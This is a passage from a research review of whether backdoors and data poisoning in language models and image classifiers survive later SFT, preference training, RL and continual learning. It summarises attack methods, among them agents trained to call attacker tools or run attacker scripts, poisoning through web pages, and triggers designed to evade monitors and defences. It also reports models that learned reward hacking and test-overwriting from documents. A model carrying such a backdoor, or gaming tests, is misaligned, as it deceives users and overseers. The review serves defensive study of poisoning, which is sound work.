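Another backdoor in the same study, which diverts a web agent from its task to the attacker's site, could distinguish between the two explanations. The agent went to the site on 69% of triggered tasks and completed only 5% of them. If the trigger appeared during RL, an outcome reward would penalise this backdoor but not the data leak. Boisvert and colleagues didn't run that experiment. They suggest future work on rewards for each step of a task, which could penalise the leak directly, but only if the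 trigger appears in training.

### When the backdoor earns reward

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* leaves out GRPO because GRPO's rewards come from a rule, so there are no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. But an attacker doesn't have to corrupt the reward if the implanted behaviour can earn reward under that rule.

Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, built such an attack on agents based on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Poisoned SFT data taught the agent to call an outside tool that the attacker controls. The tool can always return the correct answer, so an agent that calls it gets more reward than one that solves the problem itself. The attack did not alter the developer's RL data, reward or training procedure.

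After SFT, the attack success rate was 0% to 0.2%. After RL, it was 40% to 98% on inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% on a held-out evaluation. The lower held-out rates mean that much of the learned behavior was specific to the kind of task on which the agent was rewarded.

The RL formula predicts that this growth starts slowly. At a rate of 0.2%, the model tries the attacker's response about twice in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt that earns a higher reward makes the next one more likely. If the reward gap is constant, going from 0.2% to 2% takes about eight times as many steps as going from 2% to 50%. A developer who measured the rate halfway through would therefore find it still near zero. GRPO would shorten the slow phase because it gives extra weight to a response that does well when most of the others in its group fail.

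Testing before RL doesn't help much either. If the true success rate is 0.2%, a test with 100 prompts, the number Zhan and colleagues used, would record no successes 82% of the time. Zhang recommends monitoring a model's behaviour during and after RL.

The attacker could also give the agent biases, such as a preference for a certain brand, by choosing what the tool returned during RL. These biases persisted even when the agent called no tools, so removing access to the tool after training would not remove them.

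Standard guard models, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content, did not flag the attack. Language models acting as auditors had a precision of 4.5%, or about 21 false alarms for every real case, even after several rounds of refining their prompts.

The RL data was unaltered, so something in the ordinary tasks must have triggered this behaviour, which sets it apart from the other backdoors. A backdoor that requires a rare string would not activate on such data, so RL could not reward it.

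### Does coverage explain the differences?

One explanation for these results is that later training removes a backdoor when it covers both the prompts on which the backdoor acts and the behaviour itself. Anthropic's harmlessness data contains harmful requests and marks the more harmful response as the worse one, so DPO lowers the probability of harmful answers even if the model would never give one without the trigger. Bug-fixing and customer-service tasks don't prompt the model to leak data and contain no examples of leaks to avoid. In Zhang's experiment, the training covered the behaviour but rewarded it.

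Covering the prompts alone is evidently not enough to remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a web agent backdoored with a dataset that was 25% poisoned and fine-tuned it on the clean version of the same data. The attack success rate stayed at 100%. In customer service, they started from a model trained on 50% poisoned data, and the rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples.

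The result for clean PPO is harder to explain. PPO can only penalise responses that the model produces, and without the trigger these models almost never complied with harmful requests, so according to the RL formula there should have been very little to penalise. Perhaps the training dialogues drew out mildly harmful answers that the test questions didn't, or perhaps the reward model preferred firm refusals to hesitant ones, which would have raised the refusal's lead on every harmful request. The study doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

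A backdoor can also weaken greatly without coverage. SFT on successful bug fixes, with no credential uploads in the data, cut the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter programming agent from 100% to 20%. But safety training with PPO does not always remove a backdoor. According to Zhan and colleagues, a backdoor for writing insecure code stayed active in the 2024 experiment after PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Coverage could explain this if the safety prompts had little to do with insecure code, but the two PPO experiments also differed in their models, backdoors and implanting methods.

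Differences in backdoor strength, rather than in the type of later training, might explain why preference training removed a backdoor and RL on coding tasks left one in place. The backdoor that preference training removed came from as few as 90 poisoned examples among 24,500, or less than 0.4% of the SFT data. The customer-service agent learned its backdoor from 200 poisoned examples added to 4,000 clean ones, and the programming agents learned theirs from 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean examples.

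No controlled experiment has isolated coverage from these other differences. A direct test would implant two backdoors of equal strength in separate copies of one model, one that makes it give harmful answers and one that makes it upload credentials, then put both copies through the same clean preference training on harmful requests. If coverage matters, only the harmful-answer backdoor should disappear. Running RL on coding tasks with a reward that penalises uploads, and comparing runs with and without the trigger in the prompts, would also test whether coverage matters.

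Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during RL make a trait more common, rather than only comparing its rates before and after training. Applied to a backdoored model, the framework could show whether a rise like the one from 6% to 12% comes from the reward, side effects of learning the task, or chance.

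## Do backdoors planted during pretraining survive everything that follows?

Some backdoors planted during pretraining survive, including one that makes an agent run an attacker's command, but the outcome depends on the implanted behaviour and on what the later training covers. An attacker who poisons web pages has less control than the attackers in the previous sections. They supply a tiny share of the training text, can't choose when the model reads it and don't know how the developer will carry out the SFT, preference training and RL that follow.

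### What the attacker can reach

Companies usually check their post-training data closely, but nobody can read the trillions of tokens of web text used in pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to land in its regular public copies. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so these edits alone could affect just under 0.3% of that data.

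*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also get poisoned text into pretraining data through public discussion pages. Its HALFLIFE analysis estimates whether planted text survives web crawling and the developer's filtering. Filters can catch random characters more easily than ordinary English prose.

The small share of poison in pretraining data may partly help the attacker. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, mixing many clean examples with the poison made the model tie the behaviour to the trigger, and pretraining data also contains many clean examples for each poisoned one. The comparison is loose, though, because those experiments used fine-tuning.

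### Four attacks at a 0.1% poisoning rate

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, about 100 million of them poisoned. The poisoned documents appeared at random points in training, and each imitated a chat in the format of one of five existing models. The researchers later used a format that differed from all five. They then trained the models with SFT on helpful and safe responses, followed by DPO on the same datasets.

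| Attacker's goal | Implanted behaviour | Trigger? | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeats the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack, except in the smallest model |
| Jailbreaking | Answers harmful requests | Yes | No rise in unsafe answers |
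| Belief manipulation | Favours a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

Belief manipulation, which has no trigger and so isn't a backdoor, shows that pretraining poisoning can also have a lasting effect on every user.

The jailbreaking result doesn't show that safety training removed a backdoor, because the researchers found that the models couldn't reliably produce the behaviour even before any safety training. After post-training, the trigger often made them write incoherent text. A coherent answer to a harmful request is much harder to learn than gibberish, especially for a model trained on only 5% of the tokens in a full OLMo run. Souly and colleagues also point out that a model without safety training continues a harmful request with harmful text anyway, so a trigger for that behaviour has little to change during pretraining.

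Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after post-training. They give only sample outputs for the pretrained models, because most of the attacks are hard to score before a model can chat. Their results show that an effect remained, but not how much of it post-training removed. This matters little for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked almost every time. It worked about as well when the poisoning rate was cut to 0.01%, and persisted at 0.001%.

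### Fading during clean pretraining

A backdoor planted early in pretraining also has to survive the rest of it. Souly and colleagues tested this with Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point and added the backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied how many poisoned examples each poisoned batch contained and how often those batches appeared. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they trained on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

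The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly in all three mixtures the researchers followed, but at different speeds. In one mixture it fell faster than in another at first, yet was higher after 3,000 steps. They concluded that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property". If a single number described a backdoor's durability, the backdoor with the higher number would keep the higher ASR throughout.

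Two numbers are enough to produce a crossing. Let z again be the lead of the attacker's response, so that the ASR is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and suppose that clean training lowers z at a steady rate:

| Backdoor | Lead z at the start | Loss per 1,000 steps | ASR at the start | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead, slow loss | 4 | 1 | 98% | 95% | 73% |
| Large lead, fast loss | 10 | 3.5 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 38% |

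A researcher who stopped after 1,000 steps would misjudge which backdoor was more durable. The starting lead and the rate of loss correspond roughly to the strength and gradient compatibility that Zhan and colleagues measured in their agents. Souly and colleagues measured neither quantity, and because they tested only three mixtures, they make no claim about which way of mixing in the poison makes a backdoor last longest.

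They also poisoned the model near the very end of pretraining, with five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000 of 143,000. Over the remaining 995 clean steps, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. For example, it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. However, the learning rate is at its lowest at the end of pretraining, so small weight updates may explain some of the slow decline.

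Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, strings that merely resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. This soon became rare as clean training continued, while the real trigger still often worked.

A short stage of targeted fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more than continued pretraining did. Souly and colleagues used German output as a stand-in for harmful output, and imitated safety training with 2,000 German questions answered in English. After 250 steps on these, the Pythia model's attack success rate was close to zero, whether or not it had first been through 813 steps of general instruction training. Every example taught the model not to produce the implanted behaviour, so the result fits the idea that later training removes a backdoor when that training covers the implanted behaviour. The researchers don't treat this as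 a test of realistic post-training.

### A backdoor that emerges with fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues implanted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, a behaviour that ordinary post-training would not normally cover. They pretrained models from scratch with 0.1% poisoned data, then put them through clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The table gives the average ASR over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, with a file path as the trigger and poison that stated the attacker's rule in prose. In the upper row, an attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 responses contains the command.

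| Measure | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 responses | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| One response | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

The three runs behind the 30.2% average after pretraining varied widely. The lowest ASR was 1.3% and the highest 85.0%, which implies about 4% for the third. After SFT, all three were between 84% and 98%. The researchers attribute the rise to the chat format, which the model learns only in SFT. A developer who tested the pretrained model in that format might have seen an ASR of 1% and wrongly concluded that the training data was clean.

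SFT was a serious test of persistence because it updated all the weights for about 11,200 steps, and half of its main examples taught ordinary command-line work. Zhan and colleagues' agents lost most of their backdoor in 3,000 steps at a similar learning rate. That backdoor was planted during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and triggers, so we can't conclude that the stage of poisoning caused the difference in persistence.

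DPO was a much weaker test than SFT. It ran for about 220 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, compared with a peak of 40 millionths for SFT. The optimizer moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so DPO could move the weights only about one two-thousandth as far as SFT. One would expect ASR to stay steady after so little change. The preference pairs were also about harmful requests, not downloading scripts. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, DPO on similar pairs erased a backdoor that produced harmful answers, a behavior those pairs do cover.

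GRPO changed the agents more, greatly improving their accuracy on ordinary shell tasks, but the file-path backdoor stayed as strong as before. On those tasks, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of the command 67% of the time, compared with 65% for an unpoisoned agent, so a capability test would not reveal the backdoor.

### Stated rules and example conversations

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One kind imitated chats in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. The other kind stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog, a forum answer or a manual page, as if it described normal practice. At the same 0.1% poisoning rate, the results for the largest model after GRPO were far apart:

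| Trigger | Stated rules, 32 responses | Example conversations, 32 responses | Stated rules, one response | Example conversations, one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.7% | 3.2% | 50.9% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The researchers suggest that the conversations teach the model a pattern of response, while the prose teaches it something like a fact. Clean post-training consists largely of conversations, so it can overwrite the pattern in similar situations. Nothing in that training contradicts the planted fact, so the model can still use the fact when it chooses a command in a format that was absent from the poisoned data.

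The results don't establish that post-training overwrote the conversational backdoor. Its 32-response attack success rate with the file-path trigger was 0.0% after pretraining and averaged at most 4% at every later stage. The backdoor may have worked in the 32 chat formats in the poison but never carried over to the format used in testing. Testing the pretrained model in one of the poisoned formats would help to show whether post-training removed the backdoor or the backdoor never transferred.

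The poisoned prose also varied more in style than the poisoned conversations, with 50 styles against 20, though both covered 10,000 topics. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that variety matters a good deal for this kind of training. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The model applied the claim more widely when the documents were varied than when they were paraphrases of a single text.

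Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that training documents can implant something like a fact. Models trained on false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F, usually acted on them in related tasks like programming a smart oven. The models also defended these claims when another model argued against them over several turns. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, were much easier to dislodge. A backdoor that links an arbitrary trigger to a command contradicts little that a model has learned elsewhere, so it probably resembles the claims that held up. However, the researchers tested the claims by arguing with the model, which is a different challenge from thousands of further training steps.

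Behaviour learned from documents does not always last. In a separate Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. The rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Realistic post-training then removed almost all of the increase in the worst behaviours, deceiving users and overwriting the tests that graded the model's code. Weaker effects often remained, and were larger after RL than after supervised training. The researchers think this is because RL trains on the model's own responses.

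Those documents described a general tendency with no trigger, so the bad behaviour could appear during ordinary post-training, which could then favour better responses. A backdoor that activates only on a particular file path gives post-training no such opportunity. Hu, Wright and colleagues also found that supervised training left models with very little reward-seeking behaviour, but later RL that rewarded hacking brought out much more of it in the models trained on the documents. Supervised training had therefore suppressed the documents' effect without removing it.

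Pretraining can also have large effects that need no trigger and persist after post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose pretraining data contained different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. After identical post-training, the model that had read extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. The model that had read extra text about badly behaved AI also gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered model. Post-training can therefore reverse the direction of an effect from pretraining without erasing it.

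### Why the rare string reached only 10.5%

Hu and colleagues did not test why the rare string worked so much less often than the file path, but the difference in prompts may be one reason. The prompts with file paths asked the agent to set up a system, which commonly involves running a remote script, so the attacker's command looked like part of the job. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated shell work, such as checking files or logs, with the trigger in a short attached note. The researchers had removed any request to download or install something, because such requests might lead the agent to produce the command without the trigger. The agent therefore had to abandon the user's task to run the command.

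The position of the string in the prompt doesn't explain the low rate. When the researchers inserted it at a random point in the request, the ASR after GRPO was 12.5%. The ASR for rare strings can also exceed 10.5%. The three training runs ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, and one smaller model, pretrained on less text with about a tenth as many poisoned documents, reached 20.8%.

The difference in prompts also leaves some doubt about the 92.7% for file paths, since some of it could come from the kind of request and not from the path. The file-path agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of shell tasks without the trigger, but the researchers report no test of set-up requests with another company's path. For the rare string, they did run the test prompts with the trigger removed, and the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. Agents pretrained without poison never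 produced the command on any prompt, but they had never seen the attacker's web address. The model did learn more than a list of paths, since its ASR after SFT was 92.0% on paths that never appeared in the poison and 92.2% on those that did.

The rare-string backdoor was also the only one of the two that weakened during RL at every model size. Between DPO and GRPO, its average ASR fell from 13.8% to 10.5% in the largest model, from 6.9% to 4.0% in the middle one and from 3.9% to 2.1% in the smallest. The RL tasks were ordinary shell tasks, much closer to the rare-string prompts than to set-up requests, so RL may have reinforced ordinary commands in the situations where this backdoor was supposed to activate.

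The researchers used the rare string to test how little poison still has an effect after all the later training. With 50,000 poisoned documents (a poisoning rate of 0.01%), the 32-response ASR after GRPO was 0.8%. With 2,500 documents (0.0005%), it was 1.4%. They attribute the higher rate with less poison to chance, since each figure comes from one training run. In single responses the rate was 0.07%, and without the trigger it was zero.

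## What happens when a model keeps learning new tasks?

Learning one task after another tends to gradually remove a backdoor, but methods that keep a model from forgetting earlier tasks can also preserve the backdoor. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without the data from earlier ones. Split CIFAR-10, a common test, divides ten image classes into five tasks of two classes each. Training on each new task changes weights that earlier tasks relied on, and accuracy on those tasks can collapse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

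Li and colleagues found that, without a remedy for forgetting, a model gradually forgets backdoors along with earlier tasks, and larger learning rates speed this up. Most early attacks on continual learners had a different aim. For example, *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) poisoned 11 learning methods to ruin their accuracy on earlier or later tasks.

### How the remedies can protect a backdoor

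One remedy is to penalise changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains on a new task with the loss

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ\*_i)²

Here θ\* is the weights after the earlier task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F_i estimates how sensitive the earlier task's loss is to weight i. If the earlier data was poisoned, F_i can be high for weights that only the backdoor uses. If the data was clean, the penalty still protects every weight that the backdoor shares with ordinary tasks.

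The two-layer spam filter shows the effect of sharing. Its score is u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), with u = 2, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 5 at release. Suppose it then learns four new kinds of mail, none containing the trigger word. Each kind pulls u down by 0.4, and v₁ rises to keep u · v₁ at 4. Ordinary spam still scores −4, but triggered spam scores 5u − 4. A penalty that cuts each change in u to 0.04 gives a very different result:

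| After task | u, no penalty | Triggered spam let through | u, with penalty | Triggered spam let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poisoned) | 2.0 | 99.8% | 2.00 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98.2% | 1.96 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 88.1% | 1.92 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 50.0% | 1.88 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 11.9% | 1.84 | 99.5% |

The penalty preserves the backdoor even though it uses no information about the trigger. An attacker might also exploit the importance estimates directly. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) proposes a trigger generator that keeps these estimates the same for triggered and clean data.

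Replay mixes stored examples from old tasks into the training on new ones. If 5% of the old data carries the trigger and the developer stores 500 examples at random, about 25 of them will carry it, and the chance that none does is below one in 100 billion. Replay then reinforces the backdoor along with the model's old skills.

A-GEM, another replay method, uses the stored examples to correct each update. Let g be the gradient on the new data and g_ref the gradient on the stored examples. If their inner product is negative, A-GEM replaces g with

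g − (g · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

This corrected gradient has zero inner product with g_ref, so a small step no longer raises the loss on the stored examples. If some of those examples are poisoned, the correction partly protects the backdoor, much as the gradient compatibility measured by Zhan and colleagues would.

The third remedy is to freeze the weights that earlier tasks used, or to give each task its own small module, called an expert, and freeze that. Later training can't alter a backdoor inside a frozen expert, although the backdoor fires only if the model sends triggered inputs to that expert. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that all three remedies can preserve malicious behaviour in these ways. Cui and colleagues tested their P-Trojan attack with replay and freezing.

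### Ordinary backdoors fade

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested three existing attacks on a ResNet-18 that learned Split CIFAR-10, implanting each backdoor during the first task. In one test, the network learned with deep generative replay (DGR), which trains a second network to generate examples of old tasks. The researchers tracked one picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat when the trigger was added. On this picture, an attack that leaves all labels correct stopped working at task 2, the BadNets patch at task 3, and an attack whose trigger varies between images at task 4. Heatmaps showed the network's attention moving from the trigger to the dog's face.

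One picture is weak evidence, but the average rates support the same conclusion. With learning without forgetting (LwF), which trains the model to match its old answers on the new data, the three attacks had average success rates of 73% to 75% across the five tasks, and the rates fell as the model learned more tasks. Each task had only two classes, so guessing could produce the attacker's label up to half the time, and the averages may overstate how much of the backdoors remained. LwF is effectively distillation on clean data, so it unsurprisingly preserved ordinary skills better than the backdoors.

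### Two attacks that last

Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of a network that stay the same as it learns. In a ResNet-18 trained with A-GEM, they picked the 200 neurons most important to the first task and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. Different tasks also used mostly different neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two tasks.

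Their latent task backdoor exploits this stability. The attacker controls the training of a single task and places the backdoor mainly in the neurons most important to that task, identified with the same kind of importance estimate that EWC uses. All later training is clean. When the researchers put the backdoor in random neurons instead, the backdoor's loss rose sharply from the second task on.

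Their blind task backdoor acts on the loss. The attacker never sees the data but gets altered code into the training software, which adds a backdoor term to the loss of every task:

L_clean + λ L_backdoor, with the loss on each earlier task allowed to rise by at most 5%

This attack provides little evidence about persistence as defined here, because the altered code keeps training the backdoor in by making new triggered examples during later tasks. The latent attack is a better test of persistence.

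The researchers tried both attacks on six continual learning methods. These are the results for ResNet-18 on Split CIFAR-10, with the backdoor implanted in task 1:

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Clean accuracy, no attack → latent attack | ASR, latent | ASR, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | Penalises changes to important weights | 81% → 80% | 90% | 95% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 86% → 82% | 90% | 95% |
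| XdG | Uses different neurons for each task | 86% → 78% | 82% | 89% |
| LwF | Matches the old model's answers | 88% → 83% | 90% | 95% |
| DGR | Replays invented examples | 64% → 63% | 89% | 94% |
| A-GEM | Corrects updates with stored examples | 91% → 88% | 93% | 92% |

Across two networks and three image datasets, the latent attack's ASR ranged from 82% to 95%. The attack also reduced accuracy with XdG by 8 points. Starting the attack at a later task made little difference. With EWC and A-GEM, the ASR fell by less than 2 points per task on average, regardless of the starting task.

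In a ten-task test on newsgroup posts, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 93.4% and was lowest, at 85%, after the final task. The trigger made the model classify hockey posts as baseball. Because the trigger was a baseball player's name, a model without a backdoor might also have misclassified some of those posts.

The two defences barely affected the latent attack. SentiNet, which looks for a region of the image that dominates the decision, cut ASR from 90% to 89.5%. I-BAU, which searches for small input changes that fool the model and trains against them, cut it to 88% and lowered accuracy from 83% to 79%. But the attacker had trained the backdoor with an extra loss designed to evade each defence. The test therefore shows that an attacker who knows the defence can beat it, but not how well the defences work against the unmodified attack. Guo and colleagues also tested the defences only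 on LwF and did not test methods that add frozen experts.

### A much lower rate on a frozen backbone

Lin, Ye and colleagues got much weaker results from the latent attack. They froze a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only small parts on top. Although they poisoned 5% of the data in every task, which should have helped the attacker, the final ASR ranged from 9% to 68% across five standard replay methods and three datasets. With A-GEM on Split CIFAR-10 it was 20%, compared with 93% for Guo and colleagues.

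The frozen network may explain much of the gap. The attack relies on placing the backdoor in stable, important neurons, and here it could not change most of them. On Split CIFAR-10, the latent attack did no better than a plain patch, averaging 18% over the five methods against the patch's 32%. Each figure comes from a single run, though. In one part of the results, two methods also have identical accuracy and ASR to two decimal places, so there may be copying errors.

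The same study tested frozen experts on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with the patch as the trigger. Without a defence, the ASR averaged 27.5% over three runs, somewhat below the 35.8% for DER++, a replay method. The experts kept ordinary accuracy at 90%, compared with 43% for DER++, so isolation preserved ordinary accuracy far better than it preserved the backdoor.

Lin, Ye and colleagues propose a defence that cleans each task's data before an expert learns from it. The defence splits each class's images into two groups by their features and usually sets aside the tighter group, because a shared trigger gives images similar features. It then relabels images from that group and reuses those whose new labels seem reliable. With this defence, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.08%.

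If the model picks the most confident expert, a trigger that produces extreme confidence can also steer the input to the poisoned expert. In a separate run with the cleaned data, choosing the expert whose class averages were closest to the input cut the attack success rate from 1.47% to 0.07%.

### Prompt-based learners

Some continual learning methods freeze the whole pretrained network and train only prompts, small sets of numbers that the model adds to its input to steer its output. For each image, the method picks the prompts that best match. This avoids storing old data, which suits a developer who collects private data from many suppliers.

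Nguyen, Tran and Ho (*Attack On Prompt*, 2024) assume that one of those suppliers is the attacker. The supplier provides correctly labelled images of a single class and adds a faint trigger to 25 of them, or 0.1% of the training data. To design the trigger, the attacker trains a stand-in model on public images, alternating between updating the model and adjusting the trigger so that the trigger works on a model that keeps changing. The victim's model then tends to select the same prompt for any image with the trigger.

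The researchers split the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a set of unusual renderings of everyday objects, into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and poisoned a class in the first task. The table gives the ASR after the last task.

| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

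Two variants of L2P and DualPrompt that restrict the direction of updates kept an attack success rate of 97% or more throughout. CODA-Prompt's rate dropped more sharply, probably because it combines all its prompts instead of picking a few, so clean prompts still influence the answer to a triggered image. L2P's rate was 99.6% when the poisoned class arrived in task 1 of 10 and 99.9% when it arrived in task 10, so the later tasks caused little forgetting of the backdoor.

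Narcissus, an earlier attack that doesn't account for later learning, had a high attack success rate (ASR) at first, but it fell over time. On a bird dataset split into five tasks, its final ASR was about 14% with L2P and 43% with DualPrompt, while the new attack's ASR stayed above 99.9% with both.

High measured persistence can also be misleading. A trigger tuned too aggressively against a stand-in model can become adversarial noise, which fools even a model that has never seen any poison. Clean training would not be expected to remove this effect, because there is no backdoor to remove. With an ordinary loss, the researchers' triggers fooled clean learners 34% to 97% of the time. The rate dropped to zero when they changed the loss so that it no longer pushed the target class's score far above all the others. The main results use the changed loss, but the researchers make the trigger three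 times stronger at test time than in the poisoned images.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,200 stored clean images left the attack success rate against L2P at 97% or higher. Feature shift tuning reduced that rate to zero but also lowered accuracy from about 62% to between 54% and 57%, and to about 41% in one test with 600 images. It also requires images from every task, which continual learners like L2P are meant to work without.

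### Adapters, one stage at a time

Developers of large models often handle new tasks with LoRA adapters. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) studies backdoors in models that read images and text. Its trigger makes a model misdiagnose women's skin lesions as melanoma while still classifying men's lesions normally. The paper measures the backdoor by the gap between the model's accuracy for men and for women on triggered inputs. Like an ASR, this gap shrinks as the backdoor fades.

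The sequence has three stages, each covering lesions from different parts of the body. The attacker implants the backdoor at stage 1, and the developer fine-tunes LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model, with LoRA at stages 2 and 3. The researchers adapted TrojFair, an existing attack, and developed PFBA themselves. Each cell gives accuracy on triggered images.

| Stage | TrojFair: women / men | Gap | PFBA: women / men | Gap |
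|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, back, abdomen, neck | 10.1% / 74.4% | 64.3 | 11.3% / 60.5% | 49.2 |
| 2, legs, face, scalp | 70.5% / 86.7% | 16.2 | 60.6% / 90.7% | 30.0 |
| 3, trunk, chest, hands | 84.4% / 93.2% | 8.8 | 62.3% / 93.2% | 30.9 |

TrojFair starts out stronger but loses three-quarters of its gap at the first update and about half of the rest at the second. PFBA loses about two-fifths of its gap at the first update and none at the second. At stage 3, PFBA's trigger still lowers women's accuracy from 96.1% to 62.3%, while TrojFair's lowers it from 97.4% to 84.4%. As in the prompt attack, the PFBA attacker rehearses future tasks while tuning the trigger. PFBA also trains the model to represent triggered images of women similarly to one another and differently from clean ones.

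Two other adapter methods that aim to reduce forgetting, O-LoRA and SEFE, left PFBA's gap at 27.6 and 33.0 points after stage 3. Replay, in which the developer kept 25% of the old data and mixed it into later stages, increased the gap to 71 points. The increase fits the argument that replay rehearses the backdoor, but its size is doubtful because the three adapter methods have gaps of 58 to 69 points in the same comparison, about twice their values in the main results.

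Luo and Shu also write that they poisoned 10% of the training data "at each stage", although their attacker is supposed to have no access to the later data. If they did poison the later stages, some of the apparent persistence comes from the new poisoning. This could help explain why PFBA's gap on another model, DeepSeek-VL, grew from 12 points at stage 1 to 70 at stage 3.

The trigger carried over poorly to new patients. On skin images from a hospital in Argentina, which the attacker had not used, the gap on LLaVA was 5 to 7 points at every stage.

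## Can an attacker design a backdoor to last?

An attacker who plans for later training can, to a degree, keep a backdoor working where an ordinary one would fade, especially if the attacker can guess roughly what that training will contain. The attacker doesn't control the later training, so all the planning has to go into the trigger and the weights before release. Some of the attacks on continual learners did this by rehearsing future tasks.

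### Early attacks on pretrained language models

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered a victim who downloads BERT, a small language model, and fine-tunes it to classify text. The attacker publishes a copy of BERT with altered weights θ and wants the backdoor loss to be low after the victim's fine-tuning. If FT(θ) stands for the weights the victim ends up with, the attacker has to minimise

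L_bd(FT(θ))

This is hard to do directly, because the effect of any change to θ depends on the whole course of the fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues looked only one step ahead and minimised

L_bd(θ) + λ max(0, −G_bd · G_cl)

The same inner product appears in the first-order formula that Zhan and colleagues later used. The penalty is zero if a clean training step would strengthen the backdoor, and it grows if the step would weaken it. A fuller version of the attack also changed how the model represents the trigger word, so that its representation started out close to those of words typical of the attacker's target class.

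In one test, the attacker poisoned BERT with film reviews from one website, and the victim fine-tuned it on a different set of film reviews. After plain poisoning, the fine-tuned model called 14.5% of negative reviews positive when the trigger was present. Adding the penalty raised this to 99.8%. The penalty did not always matter, since plain poisoning already reached 100% when the attacker used restaurant or product reviews instead.

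These backdoors were sensitive to the learning rate. When the victim raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and used smaller batches, the attack success rate (ASR) in the same test fell to 10% for plain poisoning, 30% with the penalty and 53% for the fuller version. A model with no backdoor scored 6%.

A year later, Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, tried to make such attacks survive higher learning rates. Fine-tuning changes a network's last layers much more than its first ones, and ordinary poisoning puts most of the backdoor in those last layers. They computed the backdoor loss at every layer so that the early layers would also learn to respond to the trigger. At a learning rate of 0.0001, their backdoor had an ASR of 56.5%, compared with 18% for the penalty method and 9% for a clean model. They did not include the word-representation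 step from the fuller version of the earlier attack, which had made the most difference at high learning rates.

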